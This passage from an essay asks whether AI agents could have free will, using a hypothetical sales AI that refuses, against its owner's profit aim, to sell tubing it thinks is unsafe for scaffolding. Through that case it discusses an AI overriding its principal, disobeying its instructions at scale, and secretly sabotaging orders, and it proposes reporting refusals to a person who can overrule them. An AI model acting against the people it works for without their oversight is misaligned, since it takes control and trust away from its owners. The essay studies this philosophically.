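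List argues, following the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, that training a system to predict text could give it beliefs as a by-product, because an accurate picture of the world helps with prediction. This is his reply to sceptics who might say that a language model only produces likely text and believes nothing. Whether training has given a particular model beliefs is largely a question for experiments.

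The condition about alternatives looks harder for a computer to meet, since its exact state and inputs may allow only one output. List holds that choices exist at the level of beliefs and wants, so the possibilities at that level are the ones that count. Suppose the AI wants to earn money, wants to avoid deaths and believes that a collapse is likely. Many different patterns of numbers inside the computer could underlie that state of mind, and some might lead to a refusal while others led to a sale. Someone who knew only the AI's beliefs and wants could not rule out either outcome, although someone who knew all the numbers could rule out one.

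The claim that the AI really had more than one option is the part of List's account most open to doubt. A coin toss also seems open to anyone who ignores the details of the throw, and few people would call that more than ignorance. List can reply that we can explain where a coin lands without treating it as choosing, whereas economics, history and the courts would hardly work without treating people as choosing. But a reader who doubts that useful explanations reveal what is really possible will still think the AI had only one option.

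Control is easier to test. List says a belief or desire controls an action only if the agent wouldn't have acted that way without it and, with it, would have acted the same way in other similar circumstances. Tubing Co could check both conditions by presenting the order to copies of its AI several hundred times with small changes. If the AI still refused when the tubing was strong enough, concern for the workers wasn't the reason. If it refused tubing for "scaffolding" but sold the same tubing for a "temporary access structure", its refusal depended on the wording. Refusing every time would not count against its freedom, just as List still chooses what to drink in restaurants even though he dislikes alcohol and predictably orders something else.

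List sets out what AI would need for free will but does not claim that any current system has it. Frank Martela, a philosopher at Aalto University in Finland, claims that some do. Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?* reprints the abstract of Martela's 2025 paper, which discusses Voyager, an AI agent that plays the computer game Minecraft, and Spitenik, an imaginary assassination drone. Martela argues that the only workable way to explain either is to suppose that it has goals, faces alternatives and acts on its intentions. He calls this "functional free will" and distinguishes it from "physical free will", in which intentions would alter physical chains of cause and effect. List objects that this distinction makes the functional kind sound second-rate. He thinks free will is a feature of agents and that nobody should expect to find it in physics.

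### Commitment and guilt

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that language models don't choose anything. A model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and software then picks one, often partly at random. In Keshet's view, the AI's message to the builder is the result of many such picks, not a commitment the model makes, and its words have meaning only for the people who read them, like the "22°C" on a thermometer. Keshet concludes that models lack free will even by compatibilist standards, because they don't recognise reasons as reasons.

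The description of how models produce text is accurate, but it doesn't establish the conclusion. A neuroscientist could describe a sales manager's refusal as electrical signals passing between cells, without mentioning reasons either. Keshet's remark about consistency is more useful. A model may produce an argument that people ought to keep promises in one conversation and an argument for breaking them in the next, with no means of reconciling the two. If Tubing Co's AI refused the builder on Monday and accepted an identical order on Tuesday, it would be hard to see the refusal as a commitment. An AI with a lasting memory that cited Monday's decision on Tuesday, or explained why it had changed its mind, would be a better candidate for free will.

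In *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, two philosophers at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran accept List's conditions as necessary but say that they describe only "functional autonomy", the flexible pursuit of fixed ends. They argue that strong free will also requires the ability to revise one's ultimate goals in light of one's values. They think this takes consciousness and emotions such as guilt, because nothing can matter to a being without feelings. They also cite studies in which people attributed free will to robots only if they thought the robots were conscious. Those studies show how people use the term, which is weak evidence about what free will requires.

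Their practical worry is that developers will use an AI's supposed freedom as an excuse, saying that the system made the decision. Martela suggests that moral responsibility may move from the developer to the AI. But it doesn't have to. When an employee freely decides to cheat a customer, the employer can still be at fault for setting an impossible sales target. Similarly, Founder LLC could still be at fault for its AI's decisions even if the AI turned out to be free.

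### Wanting to have the wants one has

Harry Frankfurt offered a different account in 1971. People have desires about their desires, and he thought they act of their own free will when they are moved by the desire they want to be moved by. An addict may crave a drug and also wish that the craving wouldn't move them to act. If they give in, in Frankfurt's view, they don't act freely, because they reject the desire they act on. He used the word "wanton" for a creature that has desires but doesn't care which of them it acts on.

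The refusal alone doesn't show whether the AI is a wanton. Its concern for the workers outweighed its aim of making money, but it may have no preference about which of the two should prevail. Tubing Co could test for such a preference by asking the AI to write the instructions for the model that will replace it. If the AI kept the concern for strangers' safety and explained the sales it would lose, however the company phrased the request, it would be behaving as though it endorsed the concern. But an AI trained to speak well of safety might do the same without endorsing anything. Even a sincere endorsement would have come from the same training as the concern, but Frankfurt thought free will depends on how a person's desires fit together now, not on where they came from.

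Frankfurt also argued, in 1969, that a free choice doesn't require alternatives. Suppose Founder LLC has secretly installed a filter that would block the AI from selling thin tubing for scaffolding. The AI refuses such an order for its own reasons, so the filter never operates. It couldn't have made the sale, but the refusal seems as much its own as it would have been without the filter. If Frankfurt is right, a company can set hard limits on its AI without making every decision within them unfree.

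List disagrees and still holds that free will requires alternatives. Martin Luther supposedly said "Here I stand; I can do no other" when told to withdraw his criticism of the Church. On List's reading, Luther could have withdrawn it, but only by abandoning his values, which he wasn't prepared to do. Similarly, an AI behind a filter could have tried to sell the tubing, even though the sale would have failed. The two accounts may therefore agree that the AI's decision was free and disagree only about why.

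### The demand for an undetermined source

Libertarians require more than this for free will. Robert Kane, who developed the best-known version of their view, gives the example of a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting who sees somebody being attacked in an alley. She is torn between helping and protecting her career. In Kane's view, nothing settles in advance which effort will succeed, and either way she will have acted for her own reasons. Choices like hers gradually form a person's character. Later acts that follow predictably from that character can still be free, because the person helped to create it.

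Tubing Co's AI faces a similar conflict between money and strangers' lives, and engineers could easily add some indeterminism. Most software uses random numbers calculated by another program, so they are fixed in advance. A device that measures quantum events could instead supply numbers that nothing determines, on the usual interpretation of physics. But if the AI then refused the order nine times in ten, the tenth builder would simply be lucky. As Keshet points out, randomness makes an output unpredictable without making the system its author. Kane could reply that a random event only tips the balance between reasons the AI already has, so either result would express one of them.

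It would be harder for the AI to count as the ultimate source of its choice. Its concern for workers may come from the model provider, and its aim of profit from Founder LLC. In many current systems, the decisions the model makes at work don't change the model, so the AI can form its character by choosing only through what it writes into its memory. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* takes up Kane's point and argues that a goal supplied by a developer never becomes the system's own, however cleverly the system pursues it.

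Compatibilists answer that this standard would exclude people too, since nobody chose their own genes or first language. List adds that judges don't require people to have controlled their whole history. They distinguish a planned crime from harm done by a sleepwalker, and an ordinary signature from one made under compulsion. But having goals that somebody wrote for a purpose is different from having influences nobody planned.

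### Goals that somebody else installed

Derk Pereboom built an argument on that difference. A man called Plum kills a woman called White for selfish reasons, and Pereboom tells the story in four ways:

1. Neuroscientists control Plum's reasoning from moment to moment by a kind of radio, so that he reasons selfishly.
2. They programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly, then left him alone.
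3. His family and community trained him to be selfish when he was too young to resist.
4. He grew up normally in a world where determinism is true.

In every version, Plum acts on desires he endorses and would have acted differently if he had seen good enough reasons to, so he meets the usual compatibilist conditions. Few people would blame him in the first version. Pereboom finds no difference between any version and the next that would make Plum blameless in one and blameworthy in the other. He concludes that Plum is blameless in the fourth version too, and that if determinism is true, so is everyone else.

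The argument's early cases are science fiction when applied to people, but the second is close to a literal description of the firm's AI. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* sets out the values the company intends its model to have and says that the document's content "directly shapes Claude's behavior". Martela similarly says in an Aalto University announcement that developers who instruct an AI pass on their own moral convictions. The first case is also plausible, because Founder LLC could rewrite the AI's instructions a minute before the builder's email arrived.

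The argument is also harder to avoid for the AI than for a human. Many defenders of human free will accept that Plum is blameless when neuroscientists program him, and then look for some difference between programming and an ordinary childhood. Even if they find one, it won't help the AI, because the AI was programmed. The argument applies to praise as well as blame, so the AI would deserve no credit for protecting the workers. On Pereboom's view, the provider's engineers wouldn't deserve it either, because nobody deserves praise or blame in this basic sense.

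*Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya, 2026) gives a compatibilist reply based on an agent's "Personality Frame", its stable core of reasoning abilities, preferences and higher goals. Changes that fit this core are the agent's own, while changes that someone else forces against it are manipulation. This suggests that an AI's original training differs from later interference. Before the training there was no agent whose values anyone could override, and humans do not choose their starting character either. The AI's refusal could therefore be its own, even though its values came from the provider. But if Founder LLC reacted by deleting the AI's concern for strangers, and the altered AI then sold the tubing, it would not be acting freely.

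This argument deals well with moment-to-moment interference, but it is less convincing about the Plum who was programmed at the start of his life, because he had no earlier character to override either. A compatibilist who relies on it may have to accept that this Plum is to blame, as long as he can weigh reasons and change his mind, and that the common reaction to his case is mistaken. The philosopher Michael McKenna has defended a reply along these lines. The position is coherent and fits the thought that a person raised by strict parents can still make free choices. Still, the engineers who trained an AI are much easier to identify than the causes of a human character, and they knew what they were trying to produce, so even someone who accepts the compatibilist reply has good reason to look at their conduct before blaming the AI.

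Sekatskaya thinks current models are partway along a scale of agency, and that full free agency would need a memory that carries beliefs, plans and character over time. An AIC would be poorly suited to such an AI, because the owner or any contractor could change the AI's character.

### Whether the company itself could be choosing

The refusal might be Tubing Co's rather than its AI's. The philosopher Peter French argued in 1979 that a corporation can have its own intentions because it has an internal decision structure of an organisational chart and rules for reaching decisions. These turn the acts of many people into one corporate act, as a vote turns several opinions into a resolution.

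Christian List and Philip Pettit's more precise argument starts from a problem with voting. Suppose the builder had approached the furniture maker, and the company's three directors agreed that it should refuse if workers would stand on the tubing and the tubing was too weak to hold them.

| | Will workers stand on it? | Is it too weak? | Should the company refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First director** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
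| **Second director** | Yes | No | No |
| **Third director** | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers contradict one another. To be consistent, the board could vote only on the first two questions and accept whatever follows. It would then refuse an order that two of the three directors would have taken, even though the refusal results from their votes. List and Pettit conclude that a well-organised group can have views that aren't just a summary of its members' views, and can be an agent in its own right. List thinks that such groups may also meet the three conditions for free will, and cites the philosopher Kendy Hess, who argues that corporations act freely from reasons of their own.

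Manuel Velasquez, a business ethicist, objects that every corporate act begins with a human being. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* describes his later distinction between intentions that literally exist in a conscious mind and "as-if" intentions that people ascribe to a group, either as an analogy or because a law requires it. The voting example doesn't refute his objection, since people cast all the votes, but it makes it harder to say whose intention the refusal was, because most of the directors wanted the sale.

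Putting an AI at the centre could strengthen the case that the company is an agent, because the AI could keep the company's beliefs and goals consistent across thousands of decisions, which boards often fail to do. But if the AI makes every decision alone, there are no separate opinions to combine, and French's chart has only one box. Kuipers observes that the agency of a tiny corporation is practically indistinguishable from that of the people who created it. By the same reasoning, a company in which one machine decides everything has no will apart from the machine's, however large its business. Velasquez would probably say that such a company has only as-if intentions, with no conscious mind behind them.

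Tubing Co could test whether its refusals of dangerous orders are the company's or the AI model's by replacing the model. If the new model also refused such orders because of the company's written policies, past commitments and approval rules, there would be a case for calling the refusals the company's. If the refusals stopped, they had been the old model's. A company where directors, staff and several different AIs check one another would more plausibly be a group agent than one that runs on a single AI.

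### A representative that can say no

Founder LLC might not want an AI with free will. The company lost $80,000 on the scaffolding order and can't be sure what the AI will refuse next. An AI that can reject the company's interests seems an unreliable representative. But if it could never reject them, it would resemble a complicated tool, and blaming it for a collapse would make little sense.

The dilemma is less severe than it looks, because an agent can be able to do something without being likely to do it. Clients trust an honest accountant even though the accountant could steal from them. By the standards of List or Frankfurt, an AI could be free and still represent the company faithfully in every ordinary deal. Model providers also have a reason to want some independence of judgement. Fortune (2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that to handle new situations well, models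 must apply broad principles rather than mechanically follow rules.

An AI that disobeys the company at the same rate as a human manager can still do so far more often, because it can sign more contracts. Suppose each goes against the company's instructions once in every 1,000 contracts. A manager who signs 50 contracts a year will do so about once in 20 years, while an AI that signs 10,000 will do so about ten times a year, perhaps for the same bad reason each time.

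A company could respond by letting its AI refuse contracts on moral grounds, but not make unauthorised deals or secretly sabotage orders. A refusal can also do harm, for example if a hospital needs the tubing for urgent repairs, so the AI would have to report each one to a person with the power to overrule it. If someone at Founder LLC then overruled the AI and sold the builder the tubing after reading a warning that the scaffolding would probably collapse, people could blame that person without deciding whether the AI had free will.

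If the AI had been free to refuse and sold the tubing anyway, there would be some case for blaming it too, but free will alone wouldn't be enough. List thinks moral responsibility also requires the capacity for moral thought, which most animals lack even if they make choices. Kuipers's point that a corporation has no conscience also applies to an AI without feelings. People could still criticise the AI's decision and expect it to do better, much as they correct a child, without thinking it deserves to suffer.

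### Why the law doesn't have to wait

The injured workers would not have to prove that anyone had free will. Their lawyers would ask who sold the tubing, what the seller knew and whether it took reasonable care. The law already holds companies to contracts and makes them pay damages, even though philosophers disagree about whether a company can intend anything. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* traces the separation of legality from morality to Immanuel Kant, for whom legality concerned how people's outward choices can fit together, and morality the motives behind them.

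Where the law requires a state of mind, it can often presume one, as Delaware's draft does with an AIC's intentions. Fines and the contractual duties that Rhee proposes for AI managers don't depend on free will either.

Courts have practical ways to decide when a person's choice doesn't count, for instance when someone signs a contract at gunpoint. They could ask similar questions about an AI, such as whether a hacker had taken control of it, whether the owner had changed its instructions the night before, or whether it was working from a false load table from the builder. The answers would help decide who pays, and most would be in the company's records. A court would have to take a position on free will only if it wanted to punish the AI because it deserved it, and then the court would also need to know whether the AI could suffer.
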